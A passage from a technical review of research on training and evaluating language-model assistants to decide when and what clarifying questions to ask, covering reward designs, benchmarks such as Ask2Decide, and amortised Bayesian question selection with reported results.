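The penalty grows with the length of the conversation, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model scores engagement from 0 to 1 by judging how interactive the conversation is. In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply makes several assumptions and delivers a program at once, while the other asks about the user's preferences. A judge that sees only the replies prefers the program, but the question scores higher when the rest of the conversation is simulated, because the user's answers lead to a program that works as intended.

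However, the engagement score weakens the connection with value of information. Suppose a question raises engagement from 0.4 to 0.7, incurs a length penalty of 0.1 and leaves the result unchanged. The reward rises by 0.2, although the user has gained nothing from answering. A developer might accept this for a writing assistant, where conversation can help people develop ideas, but the same reward would encourage needless questions when the assistant is booking a flight.

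Wu and colleagues trained one version of CollabLLM on programming tasks and then tested it on questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 52.8 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 27.7 per cent of the clear ones, while GPT-4o did so on 15.4 and 4.4 per cent. The training carried over to a new kind of task, but it also made the model ask more when there was nothing to clarify. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, those who used CollabLLM spent 10.4 per cent less time than those who used the untrained model, and 15.6 per cent less than those who used a version prompted to ask questions. This is evidence that well-placed questions can save users time overall, although some participants complained that CollabLLM asked them to repeat information.

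Other methods reward the form of the question. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which deals with questions about images, rewards a clarifying question that is well formed, targets the missing context, differs from the user's wording and matches a question written by a person. This can teach a model to write good questions, but a question that matches the human-written one may still have no effect on the answer.

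### Why training may settle for too few questions

Even with the right reward, a model has to find the best policy by trial and error during training. In the flexible ticket example, suppose the model sometimes asks about the time of day, but follows up by asking about the airport only one time in five. Asking both questions scores 8. The other four times, the model buys the flexible ticket after one question and scores 6 − 1 = 5. Conversations that begin with a question then score 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6 on average, less than the 6 for buying the flexible ticket at once. Training would therefore make the first question rarer, although asking both is the best policy. It would make the first question more common only if the model already followed it with the second more than a third of the time.

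The model must also be able to use the answers. Suppose it always asks both questions but often ignores the replies. When it ignores them, it buys the flexible ticket anyway and scores 6 − 2 = 4. Asking then beats not asking only if the model uses the replies more than half the time. A model that is poor at using answers therefore learns not to ask, and then gets no practice in using them.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, found this pattern in experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks, rewarding only the final result. In one, the model compares pairs of items to infer a user's preferences. In the other, MediQ, it questions a simulated patient to choose between possible answers to a medical question. The reward rose during training, but the questions did not become more informative.

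To find out why, Zou and colleagues kept the model's questions and the replies the same but had a stronger model or a hand-written rule draw the conclusions. Informative questions were then much more closely associated with high rewards. The questions had been useful, but the trained model used the replies too poorly for the reward to reflect this.

A second test on MediQ replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered the model's score from 41.25 to 30.5 before training, and from 61 to 55.5 after training. Training had raised the score by about 20 points with real replies and by 25 points without them, so the improvement can't have come from better use of the patient's replies. The model had learned to guess better from the initial description and to stick with its first judgement.

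Zou and colleagues reduced the problem by also assigning credit to individual steps. A question counts as good if the user reveals something new in reply, and the training shifts credit toward such steps without changing the reward for the result. This improved final performance by up to 60 points. Outcome training can thus produce models that ask better questions, but it apparently often needs an extra signal about which questions were useful.

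### How CIGAsk rewards a question

CIGAsk, the method introduced in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, provides this kind of hint in two parts. One measures how much a reply helped, and the other depends on whether the original request was ambiguous. The method trains versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, while GPT-4o plays a user with a hidden intent. The outcome score is the *F1* of the final answer, which measures its overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

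The first part is the *counterfactual information gain* (CIG). After the user replies, a program takes a frozen copy of the model, one that training doesn't change, and calculates how probable it considers the correct answer. It then removes the user's reply from the conversation and calculates the probability again. The gain is

CIG = ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without the reply)

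where ln is the natural logarithm. The program limits this value to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is ln 2 = 0.69 and the question earns 0.21.

The second part is a bonus or penalty at the end of the conversation, based on labels in the training data that mark each request as ambiguous or clear.

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
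|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

In one example from the paper, the user has a table with figures for 2018 and 2019 and asks for the operating loss carryforward (past losses that a company can use to reduce future tax) without naming a year. The table below shows five conversations that the model might produce during training. The probabilities behind the question rewards are made up.

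| Conversation | Outcome and bonus | Reward for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once, right by luck | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | none |
| Answers at once, wrong | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | none |
| Asks for "more context", wrong | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.3 × ln(0.38/0.40) = −0.015 |
| Asks for "more context", right by luck | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 0.3 × ln(0.38/0.40) = −0.015 |
| Asks which period, right | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 0.3 × ln(0.80/0.40) = 0.21 |

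The last two conversations have the same total for outcome and bonus, although only one contains a useful question. Training scores each conversation by how many standard deviations its total is above or below the group average, so both receive about +1.05. It scores the questions against each other in the same way and adds that score only where the question was asked. This adds 1.41 for the question about the period and subtracts 0.71 for the lucky request for context. The two questions end up with credits of about 2.46 and 0.34, so the model learns to prefer the specific question.

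Because questions compete only with other questions, the information gain affects mainly what the model asks. Whether it asks at all depends on the outcome and the bonus. Suppose the model can't tell for certain whether a request is ambiguous, and let p be the probability that it is. If a question wouldn't change the final answer, the expected advantage of asking, leaving aside the scaling within each group, is

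0.3 × p − 0.3 × (1 − p) − (−0.3 × p) = 0.3 × (3p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above one third. If the model also earned 0.3 for not asking on a clear request, the threshold would be one half. The bonus therefore trains the model to use something like a confidence threshold for ambiguity. The threshold is the same for trivial and serious requests, and the reward doesn't include the time and effort the user spends answering.

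The reward does contain an information measure. If the frozen model's probabilities were accurate and the program didn't limit the values, a question's average CIG would equal its expected information gain about the correct answer. But CIGAsk measures the gain afterwards, using the correct answer. During use, the policy has neither that answer nor the frozen model. It responds to the conversation as it learned to in training, without calculating information gain. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also trains a model with an information-gain reward, under which an unnecessary question tends to score below zero, the score for not asking.

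### What CIGAsk learned

The main test used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and texts. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results with different parts of the training.

| Training | F1 | Asks on ambiguous requests | Asks on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the outcome | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
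| Outcome and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Outcome and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

After fine-tuning alone, the model never asked clarifying questions, even though its roughly 1,300 training examples were conversations that included them. Prompting didn't teach the untrained model when to ask either. When a prompt let it choose at each turn whether to ask, it asked on 33 per cent of ambiguous requests and 41 per cent of clear ones.

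The second row is direct evidence against the third premise. Training rewarded essentially the F1 of the answer, and the resulting policy reached 0.683. CIGAsk reached 0.795 with the same model, so a policy with a higher F1 existed and training on the outcome didn't find it. Instead, the trained policy asked about fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests. This fits the explanation by Zou and colleagues, although a longer training run might have found a better policy.

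CIGAsk's policy is far from ideal if questions are a burden. In the PACIFIC data, 16 per cent of requests are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, CIGAsk asks a question on about 14 ambiguous and 22 clear requests out of every 100. The version without the ambiguity bonus asks on only about 6 requests out of 100, but its F1 is 0.059 lower. CIGAsk is therefore better overall only if the burden of asking on a request is less than about a fifth of the value of a correct answer. That seems likely for an important financial figure, but not for every quick lookup.

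The same method led to fewer needless questions with another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked on 81.3 per cent of ambiguous requests and only 3.1 per cent of clear ones, with an F1 of 0.774. The same reward can evidently produce quite different asking behaviour in different models, so it is hard to predict how a policy will behave before testing it.

Each of these results comes from a single training run, so the differences between them may be partly luck. With the bonus set to 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.3, F1 was 0.702 or 0.703, lower than the 0.736 with no bonus. There is no obvious reason why a small bonus should be worse than none. The large changes in how often the model asks are more convincing than the differences of a few hundredths in F1.

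Using a frozen copy to calculate the information gain seems to matter. When the model in training calculated it instead, the measure changed as the model did. F1 fell to 0.607, and the model asked on only 23 per cent of ambiguous requests. The simulated user matters as well. With a small model in that role, F1 was 0.677, and in a check of eight conversations only one of its replies matched its assigned intent. A good question earns no reward when the simulated user's reply is wrong.

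*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* also reports that the trained model rarely asks on other sets of questions, and treats this as a sign of restraint. The model asked about 9.4 per cent of the queries in NQ Open, a collection of real search queries. But according to Zhang, Knox and Choi, human annotators judged about 56 per cent of those queries to be ambiguous, so the model may instead have failed to recognise ambiguity outside financial tables. It did perform well on other kinds of text after being retrained on each kind.

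The ambiguity bonus also requires someone to label every training request in advance as ambiguous or not, and the earlier result with Llama 2 suggests that being ambiguous is not the same as being worth a question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* proposes replacing the labels with an estimate of how much the model's own sampled answers differ. Another option is to train the model on the results of a Bayesian calculation.

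### Measuring whether a fact was worth asking for

Most assistants in use are general models, which may have had little training of this kind. *From Questions to Decisions* presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests how well such models choose their questions without further training. It contains 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses or routing vehicles. The model receives a request and incomplete records, and an *operator* knows several facts missing from the records. The model can question the operator and use a mathematical solver before it submits a plan.

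The benchmark gives every plan a loss between 0 and 1. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. The value of a hidden fact is then its *minimax regret*:

value of the fact = min over plans of max [ loss if the fact doesn't hold, loss if it holds ]

Suppose the cheapest delivery plan costs 100 but breaks a rule that may or may not apply. A safer plan costs 120 and is the best one available if the rule applies. The cheap plan has a loss of 1 if the rule applies, and the safe plan has a loss of 0.2 if it doesn't. Without asking, the model can guarantee a loss of at most 0.2 by choosing the safe plan, so the value of knowing whether the rule applies is 0.2.

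Minimax regret needs no probabilities, unlike value of information. If the rule applies with a probability of 5 per cent, the cheap plan has an expected loss of 0.05 and the safe one 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. The model would choose the cheap plan, and a true answer would be worth 0.05. Whatever the probability, the value of information about the rule can't exceed the regret of 0.2, because the safe plan never loses more than that. If a fact has a regret of zero, learning it is therefore worth nothing whatever the model believes about it, as long as the other facts stay the same.

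The value of one fact also depends on which other facts the model has. In one task, the model plans rides for two vehicles. The records give vehicle 1 a return deadline of 11:40, but the operator knows that the deadline is 10:00. This fact has a regret of 0.353 if the model has only the records, but 0.007 if it also has all the other hidden facts. Another hidden fact, a limit of 25 minutes per ride, has a regret of 0 with only the records and 0.141 with all the others. A model that valued one fact at a time could easily skip the question about the ride limit, as in the flexible ticket example. The benchmark calculates both values and counts a fact as relevant if either is above zero.

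Many relevant facts have a *twin*, a fact of the same form that makes no difference to the plan. In the same task, vehicle 2 must return by 10:40, which sounds as important as vehicle 1's return time, but the best plan is the same whether or not it is true. A model that chooses its questions by their effect on the plan should ask about vehicle 1's return time more often than vehicle 2's, while a model that asks about everything would learn both.

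The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "Any other constraints?" reveals nothing. It can send at most 15 messages. In the main tests, the operator is played by a language model whose behaviour was adjusted to match records of human participants. The model being tested is told that its first plan will count, so it has a reason to ask before planning.

### How current general models ask

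The table shows each model's results before it received any feedback on a plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan can't be carried out | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
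| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol's loss fell from 0.60 to 0.03 when it received all the hidden facts at the start, so nearly all of its loss came from information it had failed to get, not from poor planning. Missing information caused more loss than poor planning for the other models too, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also struggled to solve the largest problems.

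The three models that asked regularly learned 39 to 52 per cent of the relevant facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the twins, though some of these came up without the model asking. GPT-6.1 Sol learned 39 per cent of the relevant facts and 27 per cent of the twins through questions that targeted them. This preference for relevant facts disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol learned 37 per cent of the relevant facts and 39 per cent of the twins. It asked 11.2 questions per task there, more than on the small and medium tasks.

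The preference for relevant facts is therefore weak, and the benchmark is too small to measure it precisely. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95 per cent interval is 42 to 63 per cent for relevant facts and 30 to 53 per cent for twins. Each model also attempted each task only once.

Asking about a twin isn't necessarily a mistake in this benchmark. Questions carry no penalty until the operator runs out of messages, so a model that can't identify the relevant facts should ask about as many facts as it can. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 8.2 questions on average and still missed about half the relevant facts, so its more serious fault was stopping too early on many tasks. Choosing the right questions would have mattered more on the largest tasks, where it came closer to the message limit.

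*From Questions to Decisions* tested off-the-shelf models, none of which had been trained on its tasks with a reward for the first plan minus a penalty for questions, so its results don't show that training a model to ask fails. They do show that strong planning ability and a willingness to ask aren't enough. GPT-6.1 Sol had a solver that could have compared the best plans with and without a suspected rule, yet it still left out facts that made its plan impossible. The benchmark also didn't test an explicit rule on these tasks, so its results don't show whether one would have chosen better questions. *From Questions to Decisions* proposes ranking questions by their regret as a comparison for future work.

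The benchmark could also provide unusually good rewards for training, because the solver can score a plan exactly and a program can subtract a fixed penalty for each question. The choice of which plan to reward would matter, because the model may revise its plan up to twice after an operator rejects it. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its loss fell from 0.98 for the first plan to 0.62 for the last. If training rewarded only the last plan and didn't penalize rejections, a policy could learn to submit a careless plan and wait for the operator to object. That might be acceptable for a draft timetable, but not for a plan that drivers are already following.

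## Training a model to imitate the calculation

A model trained only on outcomes must discover useful questions by trial and error, and may settle on asking too little before it finds them. An explicit calculation can identify good questions, but it is slow because a program must work through possible intents, questions and answers at every turn. *Amortisation* moves this work into training. A developer runs the calculation on practice conversations, and either rewards the model for questions that score well or trains it to copy the questions the calculation picked. The trained model then produces such questions without running the calculation.

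An amortised policy is a learned policy because it chooses questions using only its weights, but an explicit formula shaped its training. Three parts of the process can each be explicit or not. The *training target* is explicit if a formula calculates it from a stated belief, as when a program gives the flight question a reward of 0.881 because the belief is 70/30. The *belief at the time of use* is explicit if the assistant writes down "morning 70 per cent, evening 30 per cent" before it asks. The *decision rule* is explicit if a procedure outside the weights uses the stated belief to choose what to do. BED-LLM has an explicit belief and an explicit rule but no training, while a policy trained only on outcomes has none of the three.

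### Earlier forms of the idea

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, trained neural networks to supply the inputs of the calculation and kept the formula. They used about 77,000 posts from StackExchange, a group of websites where people ask for technical help and others often reply with clarifying questions. For each post, their system finds the ten most similar posts in the collection. The questions people asked about those posts become the candidates, and the replies become the possible answers. The system then ranks the candidates by

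value of q = Σ P(answer | post, q) × U(post with that answer)

One network estimates how likely each answer to a question is, and another estimates how much more complete the post would be with that answer. Someone who needs help with Ubuntu should be asked "What version do you have?" before a question about their wifi card, because the version is more likely to matter. On 500 posts, the resulting ranking of questions matched the judgments of technical experts significantly better than rankings from simpler networks did.

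The formula leaves out the value of acting now and the cost of asking. The value of acting now is the same for every candidate question, so omitting it doesn't change the ranking. But without these terms, the system can't determine whether the best question is worth asking.

*Deep adaptive design*, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, amortises the choice of experiments by training a network to choose the next one directly from the results so far (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). The training target is the information gained over the whole sequence of experiments. A program estimates this by comparing the probability of the results under the true hypothesis with their average probability under that hypothesis and several others.

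Suppose a simulated user wants a morning flight from Heathrow, and this is compared with the other three combinations of time and airport. If the assistant asks only about the time, the user's answer fits two of the four combinations, so the score is log₂(1 ÷ (2/4)) = 1 bit. If it also asks about the airport, only one combination fits both answers, and the score is log₂(1 ÷ (1/4)) = 2 bits. Because the score covers the whole conversation, the program doesn't have to draw up a new list of hypotheses after every answer.

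A third forerunner, *Bayesian teaching*, trains a language model to copy the predictions of a Bayesian program. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, credit the method to Qiu and colleagues (2025), who reported that the skill carried over to new kinds of recommendation and to shopping. Qiu and colleagues' models learned to interpret evidence but did not have to choose which evidence to gather.

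### Whose belief supplies the reward

Two methods from 2026 use reinforcement learning on the game of 20 Questions to train a model to approximate BED-LLM's choices without running its full calculation at each turn. They differ mainly in where they get the probabilities used to compute the reward.

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) takes them from the model being trained. Its method, ASIG, calculates each question's expected information gain (EIG) as BED-LLM does. It also adds an outcome reward over the next three turns, with +5 for a correct guess and −1 for any other question. For the first half of training, ASIG uses only the outcome reward, because the untrained model rarely made a specific guess.

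Kriz and colleagues argue that a model's own beliefs may be too poor to learn from. Those beliefs also change during training, which changes the standard for a good question. Their method, AR-BED, instead uses a fixed list of 200 animals, all equally likely at the start. GPT-5 estimates the probability of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each animal, and a program updates the animals' probabilities by Bayes' rule and calculates the expected information gain (EIG) exactly. The model in training, the small Gemma-4-E4B, writes out its reasoning before each question, and the reward reinforces both the reasoning and the question.

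This reward averages over all the targets and answers, whereas CIGAsk's measures how much one actual reply helped. The difference matters when an unlikely answer would be very informative. If 16 animals remain, "Is it the giraffe?" gains 4 bits when the answer is yes, although its EIG is only 0.34 bits. Rewarding the actual gain would sometimes reinforce this question strongly. In a comparison on animals, the policy trained on expected gain identified 43.3 per cent of targets, compared with 34.0 per cent for the one trained on actual gain. Expected gain also did better on plants and countries but worse on celebrities.

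A fixed list can still be wrong. Kriz and colleagues trained one version with a list of 100 mammals and another with a list of 100 animals of all kinds. With the first list, the question "Is it a mammal?" scores almost nothing, because every target is a mammal. The mammal version identified 16.7 per cent of animals, against 41.3 per cent for the other version, and it was worse even when the target was a mammal. The list is used only during training, so adding the missing animals afterwards would not fix the model, whereas with BED-LLM a developer could correct the list and run the same model again.

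### Comparison with the live calculation

ASIG more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-weight model on categories it had not trained on. With a 14-billion-weight model, it gained only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. ASIG beat BED-LLM on animals with both models but not on plants. AR-BED beat BED-LLM in most of the four categories that Kriz and colleagues tested.

The policies are much faster than BED-LLM. ASIG plays a game 25 to 36 times as fast, and AR-BED takes 39 seconds per game instead of about 40 minutes. AR-BED's 250 training steps take about 3.3 hours at the reported speed. If the timings are comparable, the time saved makes up for the training time after about five games, not counting the preparation of the training data.

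The gains in success are harder to interpret. AR-BED learned from GPT-5's probabilities, while BED-LLM used the small model's own, so the comparison doesn't show that imitating a calculation works better than running it with equally good inputs. ASIG allows a fairer test because both methods use the model's own probabilities, and its results were split. Hartmann and colleagues also used their own reimplementation of BED-LLM, which did worse on animals than the untrained 14-billion-weight model, whereas Choudhury and colleagues had found large gains on animals with other models.

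Amortisation can also make it practical to look further ahead. Kriz and colleagues show this with an artificial diagnosis task with 32 diseases and three groups of eight tests. Only one group works for each patient, and a separate test reveals which one. That test provides no information about the disease, so its immediate EIG is zero. A policy trained on the EIG of the next question tended to start with a disease test, while a policy trained on the EIG of the next two questions almost always started by finding out which tests worked. The two-question policy had identified 3.1 per cent of diseases after one test, against 5.2 per cent for the one-question policy, but 75.0 per cent after five tests, against 30.2 per cent.

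The benefit was much smaller in 20 Questions. Training on two questions instead of one raised the information gained by about 0.02 bits per question over the next three questions. An open-ended guessing game may rarely call for a question that is useless now but essential later. An assistant might need such questions more often, for example when it has to ask which of two booking systems a company uses before it can ask anything useful about the ticket.

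### Copying the questions and the belief

Li and colleagues use imitation instead of rewards. Their teacher is a Bayesian program without a language model. It updates its belief after each answer and asks the question with the highest EIG. The student, Llama-3.1-8B, learns from transcripts of the teacher at work on three puzzles:

- In the circuit puzzle, it may query 18 of the 24 outputs of three hidden logic circuits and must then state all 24.
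- In the film puzzle, it asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films and then recommends one of 40 others.
- In the word puzzle, it guesses a secret word from a list of 40, with feedback on each letter.

One version of the student copies only the teacher's actions. Another also writes down a version of the teacher's belief before each action.

| Result | Untrained | Copies actions only | Also writes the belief | Teacher |
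|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three circuits correct | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Average attempts to find the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Having the student write out its belief makes little difference for circuits, because the replies already contain most of the answer. It makes a large difference for films, where the student has to infer how much the user values each of eight attributes and then score every film. To locate the problem, Li and colleagues gave the action-only student the teacher's questions and answers, and it still found the best film only 8.5 per cent of the time. When a Bayesian program instead made the recommendation from the student's own conversations, the success rate rose to 30.5 per cent. The student had learned to gather useful information but not to draw the right conclusion from it. Zou and colleagues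 found the same weakness in outcome training.

The student's written belief about films gives a best estimate for each attribute but not its uncertainty, so a reader can't use it to recompute the EIG of the next question. The student's recommendation still matches its written scores in 97.6 per cent of cases. In the word puzzle, the student occasionally drops the secret word from its list of remaining options. Its training examples never include the teacher correcting this mistake, so it usually repeats a wrong guess until its attempts run out.

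The quality of the teacher's questions affects the student. In the circuit puzzle, action-only students succeeded 50.0 per cent of the time when their teacher asked at random, compared with 92.0 per cent when they had the usual teacher. When Llama-3.1-70B was the teacher, the student never got all three circuits right. Surprisingly, a teacher with an exact belief instead of a close approximation also produced a worse student, which succeeded 64.3 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that this teacher's choices among equally good questions were harder to predict. However, they trained each version only once, and two action-only word students differed by almost four attempts even though they were trained on identical conversations.

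This approach saves no computation on these puzzles. The teacher needs 0.25 seconds per circuit episode and 3.3 seconds per film episode on an ordinary processor, while the students that write out the belief take about 26 and 120 seconds on a powerful graphics chip. If a developer can describe a task completely enough to build such a teacher, it would probably be better for an assistant to run the teacher as a tool. Amortisation makes more sense when a language model has to estimate every probability, as in BED-LLM.

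### Why the findings on transfer differ

The three studies reach different conclusions about whether a model can use its asking skill on a new task. The table shows accuracy before and after training. MediQ, from the research on outcome training, is the medical test with a simulated patient.

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIG, 7 billion weights, 20 Questions | MediQ | 46.7% | 47.6% |
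| ASIG, 14 billion weights, 20 Questions | MediQ | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| AR-BED, guessing diseases | MediQ, skin diseases not in training | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| AR-BED, guessing diseases | MediQ, other specialties | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| Imitation, films and words | Circuits, all correct | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation, circuits and words | Films, best one found | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Imitation, circuits and films | Words, found in three attempts | 9.2% | 7.5% |

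Kriz and colleagues report that training on 20 Questions helps on MediQ, but for this test they trained a separate policy to guess diseases instead of animals, using lists drawn from MediQ's answer options. The test diagnoses in the table were either absent from the skin disease list or from specialties outside training. This is still transfer, but from guessing a disease to diagnosing one. The gains were only four more correct answers out of 95 and five more out of 92, so chance could explain much of them. With ASIG, a model trained on general 20 Questions was tested directly on MediQ, and the gain was close to zero.

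The stronger evidence for transfer comes from within 20 Questions. After training on animals, AR-BED identified more plants, celebrities and countries than the untrained model. The rules and possible answers were the same for every category. Li and colleagues' student models also succeeded with circuits and film users that were not in their training data. Both methods therefore seem to teach a procedure that works for new cases of the same kind.

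Li and colleagues then made a much larger change by having a student trained on films and words query a logic circuit, a task with different questions, answers and final decision. The student asked less informative questions than the untrained model and identified the circuit in 4.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 45.7 per cent for the untrained model. In a separate test, students that had learned to rank questions by EIG on two puzzles had to rank eight candidate questions on the third. They failed to meet the standard that Li and colleagues had set in advance in all three cases.

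The training method may matter as well. AR-BED rewards any reasoning that leads to an informative question, while imitation teaches particular sequences and one way of writing the belief. When Kriz and colleagues removed the reasoning from AR-BED, the policy did worse than the untrained model on plants. Another difference is who drew the final conclusion. On MediQ, GPT-5 drew it from AR-BED's conversations, while Li and colleagues' students had to draw their own. This second difference can't be the whole explanation, because the students' questions also improved little, if at all.

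The main cause is probably how much the training and test tasks differ. That would also explain why Bayesian teaching carried over from one kind of recommendation to another. But no study has used both training methods on the same pair of tasks, so the effect of the method can't yet be separated from the effect of the difference between tasks.

### What to ask and whether to ask

None of the three 2026 policies learns when a question is worth the user's trouble.

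| Method | Training target | Belief at the time of use | Decision rule | Chooses whether to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of forum questions | Past questions and answers | Probabilities of answers | Explicit | No |
| ASIG | Calculated EIG and outcome | Not written | Learned | Only between narrowing down and guessing |
| AR-BED | Calculated EIG | Free reasoning | Learned | No |
| Imitation with written belief | Calculated questions and beliefs | Partly written | Learned | No |

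ASIG comes closest to learning when to stop asking. Every unsuccessful turn lowers its reward, so it learns when to switch from narrowing down to guessing. But a wrong guess lowers the reward no more than any other question does, and the game continues afterwards. On MediQ, a separate component determines whether to ask again or answer. AR-BED has to ask exactly five questions on MediQ, and its instructions forbid it to stop early. Li and colleagues' student models always ask ten questions about films and eighteen about circuits. In the word puzzle, every guess is also a question.

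Training on EIG also ignores the stakes, so in the folder example the model would learn to ask about the archive name before the old subfolder. Amortisation can use net value as the target instead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that their REVOIR procedure becomes EIG maximisation if the logarithmic scoring rule replaces the task's reward, and a developer could put the task's reward back in place of the scoring rule. If each question cost 0.2, asking about the name would score −0.15 and asking about the subfolder 0.75, so the model would learn to ask only about the subfolder. The developer would need the utilities and the cost during training, but the model could then act without calculating them.

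Suri and colleagues trained models to choose whether to ask, using reinforcement learning with rewards weighted by their measure of uncertainty about a tool's parameters. Accuracy on When2Call rose from 36.5 to 65.2 per cent for a model with 3 billion weights and from 36.7 to 62.9 per cent for one with 7 billion. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with the same choices: call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly, or admit that the request is impossible to fulfil. Under its guidelines for labelling examples, asking should not be treated as the safe default.

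These gains are much larger than any in the MediQ results, and they concern the decision that matters most to a user. The figures alone aren't enough to tell how much of the improvement comes from the uncertainty measure and how much from reinforcement learning on this kind of task. Accuracy also counts a needless question and a reckless tool call as equally wrong, so a model can score well without taking the stakes into account.

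## Efficiency: results, questions asked and computation

A method for deciding when to ask uses the user's attention, computation during the conversation and, in some cases, training beforehand. Reducing one often increases another. Most experiments measure only how good the outcome is for a given number of questions.

### Against tuned thresholds

Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient, predicting which of three flights a user would choose, and buying a product in a simulated web shop from a request with details removed. They subtracted either 0.01 or 0.05 from the score for each question the model asked.

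The simpler rules were to never ask, to ask a fixed number of questions, to let the model decide when to stop asking, and to ask until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. Dong and colleagues tried several fixed numbers and thresholds. The table compares the value-of-information (VoI) rule with whichever simpler rule did best in each condition. This favours the simpler rules, because a developer wouldn't know the best setting in advance.

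| Task | Penalty per question | GPT-4.1: best simple rule | GPT-4.1: VoI | Gemini: best simple rule | Gemini: VoI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.01 | 14.40 | 14.14 | 5.96 | 7.38 |
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.05 | 8.30 | 9.07 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Web shop | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
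| Web shop | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The combined scores for animals and diagnosis are consistent with a total over ten animal games and one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20. The VoI rule was ahead in seven conditions, level in two and behind in three. Its advantage was clearest for flights. With GPT-4.1, it asked 1.5 questions on average to earn the same reward that the fixed rule earned with four. It had no advantage in the web shop, where never asking was slightly better with GPT-4.1 when the penalty per question was 0.05.

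Dong and colleagues also varied the penalty more widely, using Gemini on the animal and diagnosis games.

| Penalty per question | Best simple rule | VoI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

At a penalty of 0.20, the best simple rule was never to ask. A VoI calculation with accurate inputs should have given the same result, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers.

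Dong and colleagues claim that their method matches or beats the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. Their tables contain only 15 different conditions, and the method trails the best baseline in five of them, though they may have counted three of these as matches because the shortfalls are small. The largest reported gain, 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05, is also uncertain because the full results give a lead of only 0.26 for the same model, games and penalty. Dong and colleagues don't explain the difference.

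Part of the VoI rule's gain comes from asking better questions, not from stopping at a better time. With Gemini, a fixed ten questions led to the right diagnosis 30 per cent of the time, while the VoI rule reached 55 per cent with 7.6 questions. Stopping earlier can't explain the higher accuracy. The VoI rule picks the best of five drafted questions, whereas the simple rules use whatever question the model asks. The experiment doesn't test a threshold rule that picks from the same five drafts. In the published prompts the model writes its own questions, although Dong and colleagues say they used predefined ones to isolate the decision of when to ask.

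The averages also differ in part from the paper's example of how the rule responds to stakes. In one pair of games, the VoI rule stopped after eight questions about an animal, where a 90 per cent confidence threshold would have continued to 17. Before a diagnosis, the VoI rule stopped after 13 questions, where the threshold would have stopped after nine with the wrong answer. Gemini's averages for animals fit this example, with 4.2 questions under the VoI rule and 11.3 under the threshold. GPT-4.1, however, asked more questions on average under the VoI rule than under the threshold in both games, with 11.5 against 8.5 for animals and 8.0 against 6.5 for diagnoses.

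### Ambiguous questions

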